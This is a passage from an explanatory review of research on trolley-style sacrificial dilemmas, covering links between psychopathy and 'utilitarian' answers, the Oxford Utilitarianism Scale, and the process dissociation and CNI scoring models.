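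Koenigs, Kruepke and colleagues (2012), in *Utilitarian moral judgment in psychopathy*, tested inmates of a Wisconsin prison. They counted a man as psychopathic only if he scored at least 30 out of 40 on the standard clinical checklist, whereas Cima and colleagues used a cutoff of 26. The 24 psychopaths accepted 63% of the proposed acts, compared with 51% for 24 non-psychopaths. The difference was clearest on impersonal dilemmas (76% against 59%). On personal dilemmas it was small and not significant (54% against 46%).

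Koenigs and colleagues predicted that only psychopaths with low anxiety would be unusually "utilitarian" about personal harm, because some theories trace their condition to an inborn emotional deficit. On high-conflict personal dilemmas, the 12 low-anxious psychopaths accepted 74% of the sacrifices, the 12 high-anxious psychopaths 63% and the non-psychopaths 61%. The difference between the two groups of psychopaths fits the prediction, but it was not significant on the standard test. Koenigs and colleagues also ran a test that came closer to significance (p = 0.07), but it seems to count each man's ten answers as if they came from ten different men, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

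The impersonal result isn't good evidence of "utilitarian" thinking either, since those scenarios include lying on a tax return to save money. Psychopaths may just be more willing to break rules. The patients with brain damage showed no such increase on impersonal dilemmas, so the two groups may accept sacrifices for different reasons.

Offenders may also hide what they think. Bartels and Pizarro suggest that people in custody, unlike students taking part for $3, have a motive to seem normal because their answers might affect their treatment or release.

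All of these studies asked what people *would do*, which isn't quite the same as asking what is right. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, found that psychopathic traits were related to people's choices but not to their judgments. If that is correct, some people who say they would push the man also think pushing him is wrong, so it would be strange to call them utilitarians.

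### How strong is the link?

The most useful estimate comes from a meta-analysis, *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016). It pooled 17 estimates and found an average correlation of 0.16 between psychopathy and "utilitarian" answers, less than half of what Bartels and Pizarro found. A later Chinese study of 869 people, *Do High Psychopaths Care More about Moral Consequences than Low Psychopaths* (2020), found a correlation of 0.12.

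Results vary a lot between studies, and the choice of questionnaire seems to matter. The average was 0.30 in four samples given the questionnaire Bartels and Pizarro used, but 0.06 in eight samples given the Levenson scale, another common questionnaire. There is also some sign that null results went unpublished. When Marshall and colleagues combined the dilemma studies with studies of moral reasoning, the average was 0.18 in published work and 0.03 in unpublished work, though the difference fell just short of significance.

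On the other hand, the overall average of 0.16 may be too low because of a coding error. *'Utilitarian' judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2015) supplied four of the samples, and Marshall and colleagues list one at −0.33. But in at least one study in that paper, participants rated how *wrong* the sacrifice was, so a negative correlation would mean that more psychopathic people were *more* accepting of it. If the −0.33 should have been positive, the overall average would rise to roughly 0.20, and the average for the Levenson scale would rise too.

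Even a correlation of 0.3, near the top of this range, is modest. Squaring it gives 0.09, so the two measures share about 9% of their variance (the spread in people's scores). At 0.16, they share less than 3%.

Suppose that both measures follow a bell curve, and call the top tenth of people on the psychopathy scale "callous". With a correlation of 0.3, callous people make up about 14% of those who accept more sacrifices than the median person, and about 6% of those who accept fewer. About six in seven of the more accepting people are therefore not callous, even by this fairly loose definition, so Maria's willingness to push the stranger is not enough to conclude that she is callous.

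The pooled estimate is small, but even a weak positive correlation is a problem for anyone who reads the conventional score as a measure of benevolence. Callous people should score lower on a test of benevolence, but they score slightly higher on this one. Even a correlation of zero would count against this reading. Benevolence and callousness may well both lead people to accept sacrifices, but then we can't tell from a high score which one led someone to accept them.

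### Possible explanations

It would be surprising if antisocial people, who score high on questionnaires about callousness, cared more than others about the total number of lives saved. If they did, they should also be unusually willing to help strangers when nobody has to be harmed, and they should refuse to harm anyone when the benefit is too small. They might still compare the numbers without caring about the people, as Bartels and Pizarro suspected of those who find life meaningless. But No Meaning, the measure of that belief, did not predict utilitarian answers once Bartels and Pizarro controlled for psychopathy and Machiavellianism.

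A more natural explanation is that antisocial people are less averse to causing harm. If so, they should accept more harm even when it does little good, and differ most from other people when the harm is hands-on. Bartels and Pizarro's results for single dilemmas fit this fairly well. Psychopathy correlated at 0.20 with pushing the man and 0.22 with cutting up the patient, but only at 0.09 with diverting the fumes and 0.06 with derailing the train into a man's garden. The brain-damage findings also fit this explanation.

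Other evidence fits this explanation less well. In the meta-analysis, the correlation was about as small for personal dilemmas (0.06) as for impersonal ones (0.09), though the possible coding problem may affect that comparison. *Somatic Marker Production Deficits Do Not Explain the Relationship between Psychopathic Traits...* tested whether weak bodily signals of emotion account for the link with "utilitarian" decisions and, according to its title, found that they do not. This result counts against the simplest version of the explanation, although people might be less averse to harm without having weaker bodily reactions.

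Self-interest could also play a part. In nine of Bartels and Pizarro's 14 dilemmas, the decision-maker will die unless someone is sacrificed. Psychopathy correlated with accepting the sacrifice at 0.27 on average in these nine, and at 0.15 in the five where the decision-maker is safe. For Machiavellianism, the averages were 0.27 and 0.09. One would expect this pattern if some people were mainly saving themselves, whereas a utilitarian would give their own life no extra weight. The comparison is rough, because the two sets of dilemmas also differ in other ways.

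Careless answering can also produce a correlation. Most people refuse most of the harsher sacrifices and presumably deny liking fist-fights, so someone who clicks at random will tend to score above average on both measures. But most people accept the sacrifice in the switch case, so random clicking lowers acceptance there and, on its own, should make the correlation negative. The correlation was still positive, at 0.16.

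Some students may claim to like fist-fights and to be happy to push strangers off bridges because it sounds tough or funny. If so, the correlations should be largest on the most shocking dilemmas and should shrink when people have no audience or no reason to show off. Adjusting for social desirability hardly changed the results, but the scale used to measure it is designed to detect people who want to look good and may miss those who enjoy looking bad.

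Finally, antisocial people may just be more willing to act. In most sacrificial dilemmas, accepting the sacrifice requires action and refusing it doesn't. Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, describe a version of the footbridge case that reverses this. The man is already falling into the trolley's path, where his body will save the five, and the decision-maker can rescue him by grabbing his arm. Someone who just prefers action will push the man in the original case and grab his arm in this one, while someone who wants to save the five will push him in the original and let him fall here.

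### Why the conventional score can't decide

Suppose people accept a sacrifice when their concern for the five is stronger than their reluctance to kill. Here are four invented people, with both motives rated out of ten.

| Person | Concern for the five | Reluctance to kill | Difference | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical person | 6 | 7 | −1 | Refuse |
| Carl | 9 | 7 | +2 | Accept |
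| Dina | 6 | 4 | +2 | Accept |
| Emil | 3 | 1 | +2 | Accept |

Carl cares more about the five than most people do. Dina cares about them as much as most people do but is less reluctant to kill. Emil doesn't care much about saving the five or about having to kill. They all accept the sacrifice by the same margin, and more dilemmas of the same kind won't distinguish between them.

The same problem affects correlations. Let *T* be an antisocial trait, *O* concern for the outcome and *H* harm aversion, and suppose that the conventional score rises with *O* − *H*. Then:

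cov(*T*, *O* − *H*) = cov(*T*, *O*) − cov(*T*, *H*)

"Cov" stands for covariance, which is positive when two things tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. The left-hand side is positive if antisocial people care more about outcomes and are as averse to harm as everyone else. It is also positive if they care less about outcomes but their harm aversion is lower by a larger amount. So psychopathy can correlate positively with the score whether antisocial people care more, less or equally about saving lives.

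Gawronski and Ng think it more likely that people high in psychopathy care less about causing harm than that they care more about everyone's wellbeing. Their interpretation is reasonable, but it relies on what psychologists already know about psychopathy, not on the dilemma answers.

To separate the motives, researchers need cases in which the harm isn't worth it, such as killing one person to spare five others a stomach ache. Carl and Dina would refuse, while Emil might see little reason to. In studies that include such cases, antisocial people look more like Emil than Carl. In *Is It Fair to Kill One to Save Five?* (2024), for example, people higher in psychopathy showed both less harm aversion and less concern for outcomes.

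## Do "utilitarian" answers express concern for everyone's good?

Carl accepts the sacrifice because he cares unusually strongly about the five, but he may not be a utilitarian. He might care a lot about five people about to die in front of him and very little about five people dying of malaria on another continent. Under utilitarianism, he should count both groups equally and give up a good deal of his own comfort to help either.

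### Rejecting one rule

A utilitarian rejects every moral rule that stands in the way of the best outcome, including rules about killing, lying, keeping promises and putting one's own children first. Someone who approves of pushing the stranger has set aside one such rule in one unusual situation. Kahane notes that nearly everybody rejects some such rules. Socialists reject strict rules about property, and liberals reject rules about purity, but that doesn't bring either group closer to utilitarianism. *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* points out by analogy that an atheist rejects all religious rules, but someone who rejects a religious rule against eating pork may be a Christian fundamentalist.

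Egoists think that people should pursue only their own interests. Like utilitarians, they do not think that breaking a rule against killing is wrong in itself. But they lack impartial beneficence, which is equal concern for everyone's welfare, including that of distant strangers, even when this requires self-sacrifice. Kahane regards this concern as the core of utilitarianism and the permission to harm people as only a consequence of it.

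Ordinary morality can also lead someone to accept the sacrifice. Most people think it is better to save more lives than fewer, and that an emergency can justify breaking a rule. Few agree with Kant that it is wrong to lie even to prevent a murder. Someone could reason this way about the footbridge without believing, as a utilitarian must, that we are required to kill one person to save two, or 50 to save 51, whoever they are.

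This argument shows only that people can accept the sacrifice without being impartially concerned for everyone's good. Those who accept it might still be more impartial than others on average, and researchers can test whether they are.

### Four studies of impartial concern

The 2015 paper reports four online studies of Americans. In the first, 194 people answered four hands-on dilemmas, including the footbridge, and judged six kinds of business misconduct, such as an executive padding his expenses by $3,000 a year. They also filled in a questionnaire on primary psychopathy, the callous and selfish side of psychopathy. People who accepted more sacrifices tended to score higher on primary psychopathy (a correlation of 0.29) and to judge the misconduct more leniently (0.25).

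Weak aversion to violence doesn't explain the leniency, since padding an expense account involves no violence. Psychopathy explains much of it. With psychopathy held constant, the number of sacrifices people accepted no longer predicted leniency significantly, although their ratings of how wrong the sacrifices were still did, at 0.16. But the paper concedes that a real utilitarian might also take a relaxed view of conventional rules, so this study can't settle the matter. The other three looked for more direct signs of impartial concern:

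- **Donation, humanity and egoism (283 people).** Participants imagined a $100 bonus and said how much of it they would give anonymously to a charity working in poor countries, with their employer doubling the gift. They rated how close they felt to people in their community, in their country and all over the world. They also rated three egoist statements, one of which was that an action isn't rational unless it aims at one's own interest.
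- **Views on real issues (190 people).** Participants rated four views typical of utilitarian writers, for example that well-off people in the West ought to help the poor abroad.
- **"Greater good" dilemmas (232 people).** Participants judged seven stories that set the greater good against self, family or country. In one, a man can save either his mother or an important peace negotiator. The stories spelled out which choice would do more good, because someone with utilitarian leanings might refuse to donate simply from doubt that aid works.

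In the table, a positive number means that people who accepted more sacrifices scored higher on the measure. In the last two rows, participants rated how *wrong* the sacrifice was, so the table reverses the signs.

| Measure | Correlation with accepting sacrifices | With psychopathy held constant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identification with all humanity | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Imagined donation | −0.12 | −0.07 |
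| Belief that only self-interest is rational | 0.16 | No association |
| Utilitarian views on real issues | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| "Greater good" dilemmas | 0.04 | 0.07 |

If "utilitarian" answers expressed concern for everyone's good, every row except the one on self-interest should show a clearly positive number, but none does, with or without the adjustment for psychopathy. The measures weren't just noise, since people with utilitarian views on real issues also pledged more of the imagined bonus (0.49). In the study of those views, psychopathy was unrelated to the dilemma answers, so callous respondents can't have masked a link.

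These samples were large enough to rule out a strong link but not a weak one. For the "greater good" dilemmas, the 95% confidence interval runs up to about 0.17.

The only measure of real behaviour, a donation task in the last study, was uninformative. Participants could donate part of a bonus of up to $1. They gave 36 cents on average, and 41% gave nothing. Donations were unrelated to answers on the sacrificial dilemmas, but they were also unrelated to psychopathy and to answers on the "greater good" dilemmas, several of which were about donating.

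The paper also claims that psychopathic people's "utilitarian" judgments are highly sensitive to self-interest. Participants overall accepted about half of the sacrifices that would also save their own lives, and about 40% of those that would save only others. Among people high in psychopathy, this gap was larger when they predicted what they would do, but not significantly larger when they judged what was right. The claim therefore holds better for their predicted actions than for their moral judgments.

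In the last study, participants who scored higher on psychopathy rated the sacrifices as less wrong (r = −0.33). The meta-analysis seems to have included one correlation with the wrong sign, very probably this one.

More psychopathic people were also more willing to say that a man shouldn't favour his mother or his country over the greater good (0.19), presumably because they have weaker attachments. Someone who cares about nobody treats strangers and relatives alike, so even an impartial answer like this can come from indifference.

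### The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale

Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, set out to measure both sides of utilitarianism directly. They collected 94 statements and asked 11 moral philosophers, including the utilitarian Peter Singer, how well each one separated utilitarians from other people. Then 960 people rated their agreement with the remaining 77 statements from 1 to 7.

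A factor analysis, which groups statements that people tend to answer alike, produced four groups: impartial beneficence, harming people for a greater good, traditional morality (such as retribution and sexual rules), and lying and promise-breaking. This supports Kahane's argument about rules, because if people who reject one rule tended to reject them all, the statements about harm, lying and tradition should have formed a single group.

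The final Oxford Utilitarianism Scale has nine items in two subscales:

- *Impartial beneficence* (five items). One is that a person is morally required to sacrifice a leg if nothing else will save someone's life. Another is that it is wrong to keep money one doesn't need when it could do a lot of good elsewhere.
- *Instrumental harm* (four items). One is that it is right to harm an innocent person if this is necessary to help several others. Another is that torturing an innocent person is permissible if it would stop a bomb from killing hundreds.

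Kahane and colleagues dropped the items on traditional morality because many non-utilitarians also reject traditional rules. They dropped those on lying and promises because few people think lying is always wrong.

The two subscales turned out to be almost unrelated. They correlated at 0.04 in the first sample and at 0.14 in a new sample of 282 people, who also completed other measures:

| Measure | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
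| --- | --- | --- |
| Empathic concern | 0.33 | −0.16 |
| Identification with all humanity | 0.33 | −0.19 |
| Primary psychopathy | 0.09 (not significant) | 0.30 |
| Imagined donation | 0.40 | 0.03 (not significant) |
| Agreement with a full statement of utilitarianism | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| "Greater good" dilemmas | 0.50 | 0.07 (not significant) |
| Accepting sacrifices in three dilemmas | 0.21 | 0.32 |

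Earlier studies had concluded that empathic people are less utilitarian. This evidence suggests they are less willing to harm people for a greater good but more willing to make personal sacrifices for strangers. According to Kahane and colleagues' two-dimensional model, a utilitarian outlook in most people consists of two separate tendencies, and the traits that strengthen one can weaken the other.

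The bottom row fits the model poorly. People high in impartial beneficence were more accepting of the sacrifices, and the difference between 0.21 and 0.32 was not significant. The 0.21 is highly significant, although Gawronski and Ng describe this research as finding no reliable link between dilemma answers and impartial beneficence.

Kahane and colleagues admit that the result surprised them. They suggest they may have selected items for the two subscales that fit together unusually well. They also note that a rating of how wrong an act is can't distinguish a person who thinks the push is fine from one who thinks it is wrong but not absolutely forbidden. The wording of one impartial beneficence item, which states that failing to help someone is just as wrong as actively harming them, may also contribute. Anyone who believes that should regard leaving five people to die as worse than killing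 one, so the item is already partly about trolley cases.

The new result doesn't flatly contradict the earlier ones. With 282 people, a correlation of 0.21 is compatible with a true value as low as 0.10, which the 2015 data didn't rule out. Averaging the 0.21 with the two closest 2015 results (0.03 and 0.04), weighted by sample size, gives roughly 0.1.

Even with a correlation of 0.21, we can infer little about any one person from their answers. If both measures follow a bell curve, the most impartial tenth of the population makes up about 13% of people who accept more sacrifices than the median person, and about 7% of those who accept fewer. For the most callous tenth, the figures were 14% and 6%, using the higher estimates for psychopathy. If Maria would push the stranger, she is slightly more likely to be unusually impartial, but also slightly more likely to be unusually callous.

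### Same answers, different values

Suppose three people, Farah, Greg and Hana, take both tests. Farah and Greg each accept six of the ten sacrifices, and both rate the four instrumental harm items 5, 4, 5 and 6, an average of 5.0. On the five impartial beneficence items, Farah answers 6, 6, 7, 6 and 6, while Greg answers 1, 1, 2, 2 and 1. Hana agrees with Farah about helping strangers but refuses nearly every sacrifice.

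| | Farah | Greg | Hana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional score | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Instrumental harm | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| Impartial beneficence | 6.2 | 1.4 | 6.2 |
| Average of all nine items | 5.7 | 3.0 | 4.1 |

The conventional score groups Farah with Greg and puts Hana at the opposite end, even though Farah and Hana would both give away their spare money and Greg would keep his. Kahane and colleagues similarly contrast a psychopath who would harm anyone with an altruist who has given a kidney to a stranger but recoils from pushing someone off the footbridge. Conventional scoring labels the psychopath "strongly utilitarian" and the altruist "strongly deontological", although the altruist is arguably much closer to utilitarianism.

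The overall average on the Oxford scale can mislead too. Someone with lukewarm opinions about everything would also get Hana's 4.1. Kahane and colleagues recommend looking mainly at the two subscales. Farah's combination is rare. The average person scored 3.65 on impartial beneficence, and only 4% of the 282 people averaged 5 or more over the whole scale.

### Philosophers' answers

Consequentialist philosophers accept more sacrifices than other philosophers. Conway cites the survey that found this, along with two studies by Nick Byrd (2022) in which philosophers who favoured consequentialism over deontology were more likely to pull the switch. A test of utilitarian values should identify people who call themselves utilitarians, and among philosophers the dilemmas do so to some extent.

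Evidence that the dilemmas pick out utilitarian philosophers doesn't show that they pick out utilitarians elsewhere, because willingness to harm people for the greater good is a good guide to impartial concern among philosophers but a very poor one among the general public. Kahane and colleagues gave their scale to 81 people working in moral philosophy, more than half of them graduate students. Their scores for impartial beneficence and instrumental harm correlated at 0.75, compared with 0.14 among the general public. Both scores also correlated with how utilitarian the philosophers said they were (0.73 for impartial beneficence and 0.69 for instrumental harm).

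The 0.75 correlation may be somewhat inflated, because Kahane and colleagues recruited people from both ends of the debate, which raises correlations. Their mailing lists included those of the Centre for Effective Altruism, where many people lean utilitarian, and a conservative Catholic bioethics centre.

Kahane and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference. Philosophical training may push people to make their views consistent. Someone drawn to impartial concern might then come to accept its harsher implications, or someone who already accepts harm might look for a theory that justifies it. Alternatively, moral philosophy may attract people in whom the two tendencies already go together. The correlation was about as high among graduate students (0.74) as among more senior philosophers (0.78), and years in the field didn't predict scores. This fits the second explanation slightly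 better, though training might have its effect early.

Conway agrees that philosophers' answers don't settle what other people's answers mean, and calls the step from one to the other "a non sequitur".

### Cold utilitarians and narrow measures

A defender of the dilemmas might say that the 2015 studies measured the wrong thing. Utilitarianism is a view about what people ought to do, and someone could conclude that everyone's welfare counts equally without feeling warmly towards humanity. The objection has some force against the measure of identification with humanity, which is based on feelings of closeness, and perhaps against the use of donations as a measure, since people often fail to do what they think they should.

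This objection has much less force against the other measures. The questions about real issues and the "greater good" dilemmas were about what is right or wrong, and accepting sacrifices didn't predict those answers either. The studies also tested only whether people who accept sacrifices are slightly more inclined than others to help strangers, which doesn't require extreme altruism. Results from the Oxford scale do leave room for cold utilitarians, since psychopathy was unrelated to impartial beneficence rather than negatively related to it. But to defend the conventional score, they would have to be common among people who accept sacrifices, and then that score should predict impartial moral views better than it does.

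Another defence is that a narrow measure can be a good measure of a narrow trait, as a spelling test is of spelling. *Sacrificial utilitarian judgments do reflect concern for the greater good* (Conway, Goldstein-Greenwood and colleagues, 2018) defends Greene's use of "utilitarian" as a label for the answer, not for the motives behind it. The paper distinguishes five levels at which a judgment can be utilitarian. At the lowest, the judgment only agrees with what utilitarianism recommends. At higher levels, it comes from adding up costs and benefits, from real concern for the greater good in that situation, from such concern in general, or from deliberately applying the theory. The paper also uses process dissociation to argue that ordinary people's answers partly reflect a moral concern to minimise harm.

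Everett and Kahane (2020) reply in *Switching Tracks?* that if "utilitarian" covers any judgment that agrees with utilitarianism, it must also cover the judgment that we should make large sacrifices for distant strangers. It would then be wrong to report that empathic people make fewer "utilitarian" judgments, because they are less likely to endorse harming one person to save others but more likely to endorse making these sacrifices for strangers.

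The two sides disagree less about the facts than the titles of their papers suggest. Everett and Kahane quote Conway and colleagues' own description of what the answers reflect at best, "a commitment to the local minimization of harm". Someone can want fewer deaths on this track without wanting to do the most good for everyone. The studies of impartial concern give no reason to doubt that people have this local concern, and Conway and colleagues don't claim that it extends much further. The spelling-test defence therefore works for researchers who want to study attitudes to instrumental harm, but not for anyone who wants to call a person, or a whole population, utilitarian.

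Everett and Kahane reach much the same conclusion. They regard the dilemmas as a powerful tool for studying instrumental harm, but consider instrumental harm only one of several points where utilitarianism conflicts with ordinary morality. They recommend replacing "utilitarian judgment" with "pro-sacrificial judgment", which implies nothing about motives, and using separate dilemmas to study impartial beneficence.

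### One process or two?

Everett and Kahane also argue that different mental processes probably underlie the two tendencies. In an experiment reported in *Priming intuition disfavors instrumental harm but not impartial beneficence* (2019), encouraging people to rely on intuition made them less accepting of instrumental harm but had no comparable effect on impartial beneficence. If deliberate reasoning produced every kind of utilitarian judgment, relying on intuition should have reduced both.

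Later work disputes this. Simpson (2024), in *Cognitive Reflection Drives Utilitarian Judgment in Self-Sacrificial and Other-Sacrificial Dilemmas*, links reflective thinking to "utilitarian" judgments both when people must sacrifice others and when they must sacrifice themselves. Kahane and colleagues had found that enjoying effortful thought predicted neither half of their scale, but enjoying thought is different from being good at checking one's first reaction. If Simpson is right, the two tendencies the scale measures could share a mental process and still be nearly unrelated across people, because other traits, such as empathy, would affect them differently.

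### How well the scale travels

Researchers have translated the Oxford scale into more than a dozen languages, and *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) adapts it for language models. Translated versions usually keep the scale's two-part structure, but not always. In *The German translation of the Oxford utilitarianism scale*, Ambrasė, Hendrickx and colleagues (2025) found that two factors fitted the answers of 378 Germans well, although a different German translation had failed the same kind of test. They also report that the Turkish version showed the reverse of the scale's usual relationship with empathy.

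They also found that agreement with impartial beneficence was lower in a sample of 348 people tested after the COVID-19 pandemic than in the sample tested before it. But the two samples were made up of different people, and 39 participants who took the test both during and after the pandemic gave stable answers.

A Chinese study gives a more serious reason to doubt that impartial beneficence and instrumental harm are nearly independent. *People Who Identify with All of Humanity* (2026) reports how consistently participants answered the items, using a statistic that reaches 1 when all items move together. It was 0.79 for impartial beneficence, 0.86 for instrumental harm and 0.89 for all nine items combined. If the two halves were nearly independent, the combined figure should have been lower. The three figures imply that the halves correlated at roughly 0.7, about as strongly as they did among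 Western moral philosophers.

Perhaps the two tendencies go together in that population. But agreeing is the utilitarian answer on all nine items, so people who tend to agree with any statement will score high on both halves. Rewording some items so that disagreeing is the utilitarian answer would help distinguish these explanations.

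## Can the motives behind an answer be separated?

Carl and Emil accept the same sacrifices, Carl because he cares a lot about the five and Emil because killing doesn't bother him much. Their answers should differ when a killing would do little good. Conway and Gawronski (2013), in *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making*, used this idea to build process dissociation, a scoring method that estimates harm aversion and concern for outcomes separately.

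### How process dissociation works

Participants answer two versions of each dilemma. In the *incongruent* version, the harm produces the better outcome, so harm aversion and concern for outcomes favour opposite answers. Conventional tests use only dilemmas of this kind. In the *congruent* version, the harm outweighs the benefit, so both motives favour refusing. *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures* (Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of sacrificing animals in experiments. Participants judge whether this is acceptable if it could lead to a life-saving drug (incongruent) or to a cosmetic that keeps skin smooth (congruent).

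Conway and Gawronski treat each answer as the result of up to three steps:

1. With probability *U*, the person goes by the outcome, which means accepting the harm in the incongruent version and refusing it in the congruent one.
2. Otherwise, with probability *D*, the person refuses to cause harm in either version.
3. If neither happens, the person accepts the harm in either version.

*U* stands for concern for outcomes and *D* for harm aversion. A person can refuse a congruent harm at step 1 or step 2, but can refuse an incongruent harm only at step 2. So:

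P(refuse, congruent) = *U* + (1 − *U*)*D*

P(refuse, incongruent) = (1 − *U*)*D*

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *U*, and the second then gives *D*:

*U* = P(refuse, congruent) − P(refuse, incongruent)

*D* = P(refuse, incongruent) / (1 − *U*)

Suppose Carl and Emil each answer 20 pairs of dilemmas.

| | Carl | Emil |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incongruent harms refused | 6 of 20 (30%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
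| Congruent harms refused | 19 of 20 (95%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Conventional score | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| *U* | .95 − .30 = .65 | .60 − .30 = .30 |
| *D* | .30 / .35 = .86 | .30 / .70 = .43 |

Carl scores higher on both. His *D* is twice Emil's, even though they refuse equally many incongruent harms, because Carl reaches step 2 only 35% of the time and must refuse in most of those cases for his overall refusal rate to be 30%. Emil reaches step 2 70% of the time and refuses in fewer than half of those cases.

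Conway and Gawronski tested whether they could change one estimate without changing the other. A distracting mental task lowered *U* but not *D*, and a procedure meant to increase empathy raised *D* but not *U*. We would expect this pattern if the two estimates reflect different things.

### Callous people and moral people

Conway and colleagues used process dissociation to re-examine the finding that antisocial people give more "utilitarian" answers. With conventional scoring, they reproduced many of Kahane and colleagues' 2015 results. With process dissociation, antisocial traits were associated with lower *D*, not higher *U*. In his exchange with Kahane, Conway adds that antisocial people's *U* is also lower, though by less than their *D*. He says they accept sacrifices because they "leap at the opportunity to cause harm" if they have any excuse, not because they care more about the five.

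People high in moral identity, meaning they care strongly about being moral, show the opposite pattern and score higher on both *U* and *D*. So do people with a strong moral conviction that harm is wrong, and people who hate to see others suffer. Conway takes this to mean that they experience a real dilemma, because they want to save the five but don't want to kill anyone.

Most of these findings disappear with conventional scoring. The conventional score is 1 − (1 − *U*)*D*, which rises with *U* and falls with *D*, so if moral people are higher on both, the two differences can cancel, as they do for Carl and Emil.

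This is a good answer to the charge that the dilemmas measure only callousness. If they did, people who care about morality shouldn't be more sensitive to whether the harm does any good. But the answer depends on the congruent dilemmas, which the conventional score leaves out. Conway and colleagues defend the use of dilemmas in research but accept that a conventional score can't show whether a person is more like Carl or more like Emil. A high *U* doesn't show impartial beneficence either, since people can put saving lives above making a cosmetic without caring about distant strangers.

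The moral identity result might also arise because people who want to seem moral, or who read more carefully, refuse more congruent harms. Refusing to kill for a trivial benefit is plainly the respectable answer, and giving it more often raises both *U* and *D* if answers to the incongruent dilemmas stay the same.

### Better reasoning or more careful reading?

Patil and colleagues wanted to know whether people who reason well accept sacrifices because they weigh outcomes or because they mind harm less. They measured reasoning with questionnaires about enjoying and relying on analytical thought, with logic problems, and with the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer. They also used a learning game in which players choose spaceships to reach planets where aliens hand out treasure. Players who plan ahead make different choices from players who repeat whatever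 earned treasure last time, so the game measures deliberate thinking through behavior rather than self-report.

Two studies with 1,236 participants used conventional dilemmas and were inconclusive. In five studies with 2,125 participants that used process dissociation, better reasoners tended to have higher *U* scores, while reasoning was, on average, unrelated to *D*. Patil and colleagues conclude that good reasoners accept sacrifices because they care more about outcomes, not because they are less averse to harm. In another study of 50 people, those with thicker cortex in a region associated with reasoning accepted more sacrifices. But this study also used conventional dilemmas, so it can't show which motive was involved.

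The "no relationship" with *D* is an average of results that varied a good deal between measures. Patil and colleagues also cite Byrd and Conway (2019), who found that people who did well on logic problems scored higher on both *U* and *D*.

A more basic problem is that *U* is the difference between a person's answers to two versions of a story, and people who don't read closely may miss that the versions differ. Someone who clicks at random will refuse about half the time in both versions and get a *U* of about 0 and a *D* of about .50, whatever their values. Good reasoners may therefore have a higher *U* partly because they pay attention. But carelessness probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because it would also pull *D* towards .50 unless attentive people's *D* were already close to that.

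### People who prefer to do nothing

In both versions of a process dissociation dilemma, accepting the harm means acting. Someone who just dislikes intervening will refuse in both versions and get a high *D*, even if they have no special objection to harm. To deal with this, Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues developed the CNI model in *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas* (2017). They added two more versions of each dilemma, in which a moral norm calls for action instead of forbidding it.

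In one of their dilemmas, the participant is a hospital director in a developing country, and a foreign student volunteering there has caught a contagious virus. In two versions, a drug would stop the virus from spreading but kill the student. In the other two, she will die unless the director takes her out of quarantine and sends her home for treatment, which might spread the virus.

| Proposed act | What the virus does to others | Norm | Better outcome | Probability of acting |
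| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Give the drug | Kills children and old people | Forbids acting | Acting | *C* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*) |
| Give the drug | Causes stomach cramps | Forbids acting | Not acting | (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*) |
| Send her home | Causes stomach cramps | Requires acting | Acting | *C* + (1 − *C*)*N* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*) |
| Send her home | Kills children and old people | Requires acting | Not acting | (1 − *C*)*N* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*) |

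With probability *C*, the person chooses the option with better consequences. Otherwise, with probability *N*, they follow the norm. If they follow neither the consequences nor the norm, they choose inaction with probability *I* and action with probability 1 − *I*. *I* therefore measures a general preference for inaction (above .50) or action (below .50).

The first row is an ordinary sacrificial dilemma, and the first two rows together are a process dissociation pair. Putting those two rows into the earlier formulas gives *U* = *C* and *D* = *N* + (1 − *N*)*I*. So if the CNI model is right, *U* measures what it is meant to, but *D* mixes respect for the norm with a preference for doing nothing.

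Studies using the two models have found different effects of distraction. Conway and Gawronski found that it lowered *U*. In two studies with the CNI model, each with 194 people, it raised *I*, from .47 to .52 and from .46 to .55. By the formula above, a rise in *I* should appear in process dissociation as a higher *D*, not a lower *U*, so the choice of model doesn't explain the disagreement. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because *C* also fell slightly in both CNI studies (from .21 to .18 and from .21 to .17), though neither drop was significant.

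### Psychopathy in the CNI model

The most striking CNI results concern psychopathy. Gawronski, Conway and colleagues (2020), in *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making*, report these estimates from a study of 198 people, in which the high-psychopathy group came from the top quarter of a larger sample:

| | Low psychopathy | High psychopathy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *C* (consequences) | .27 | .13 |
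| *N* (norms) | .36 | .00 |
| *I* (inaction) | .59 | .53 |

All three differences are significant. Using the formula in the first row of the virus table, we can work out how often each group should accept an ordinary sacrifice:

Low psychopathy: .27 + (.73 × .64 × .41) = .46

High psychopathy: .13 + (.87 × 1.00 × .47) = .54

The high-psychopathy group accepts more sacrifices than the low-psychopathy group, although consequences guide only half as many of its answers. Most of its acceptances come from people who follow neither the consequences nor the norm and happen to choose to act. By the formula in the second row, it should also accept about 41% of harms that aren't worth it, compared with 19% for the low group.

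In a companion study of 184 people, all three differences were smaller, and only the one in *N* was significant. Later studies have replicated the finding about norms. According to PsyPost's *New scientific findings provide a deeper understanding of how psychopathic traits influence moral decisions*, one of them linked most psychopathic traits to lower *N* and a greater readiness to act, though boldness was not linked to readiness to act.

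Luke and Gawronski (2021), in *Psychopathy and Moral Dilemma Judgments*, examined whether people high in psychopathy misunderstand what society considers right or have different personal standards. They found evidence of both, so Cima and colleagues' conclusion that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care may be only partly correct.

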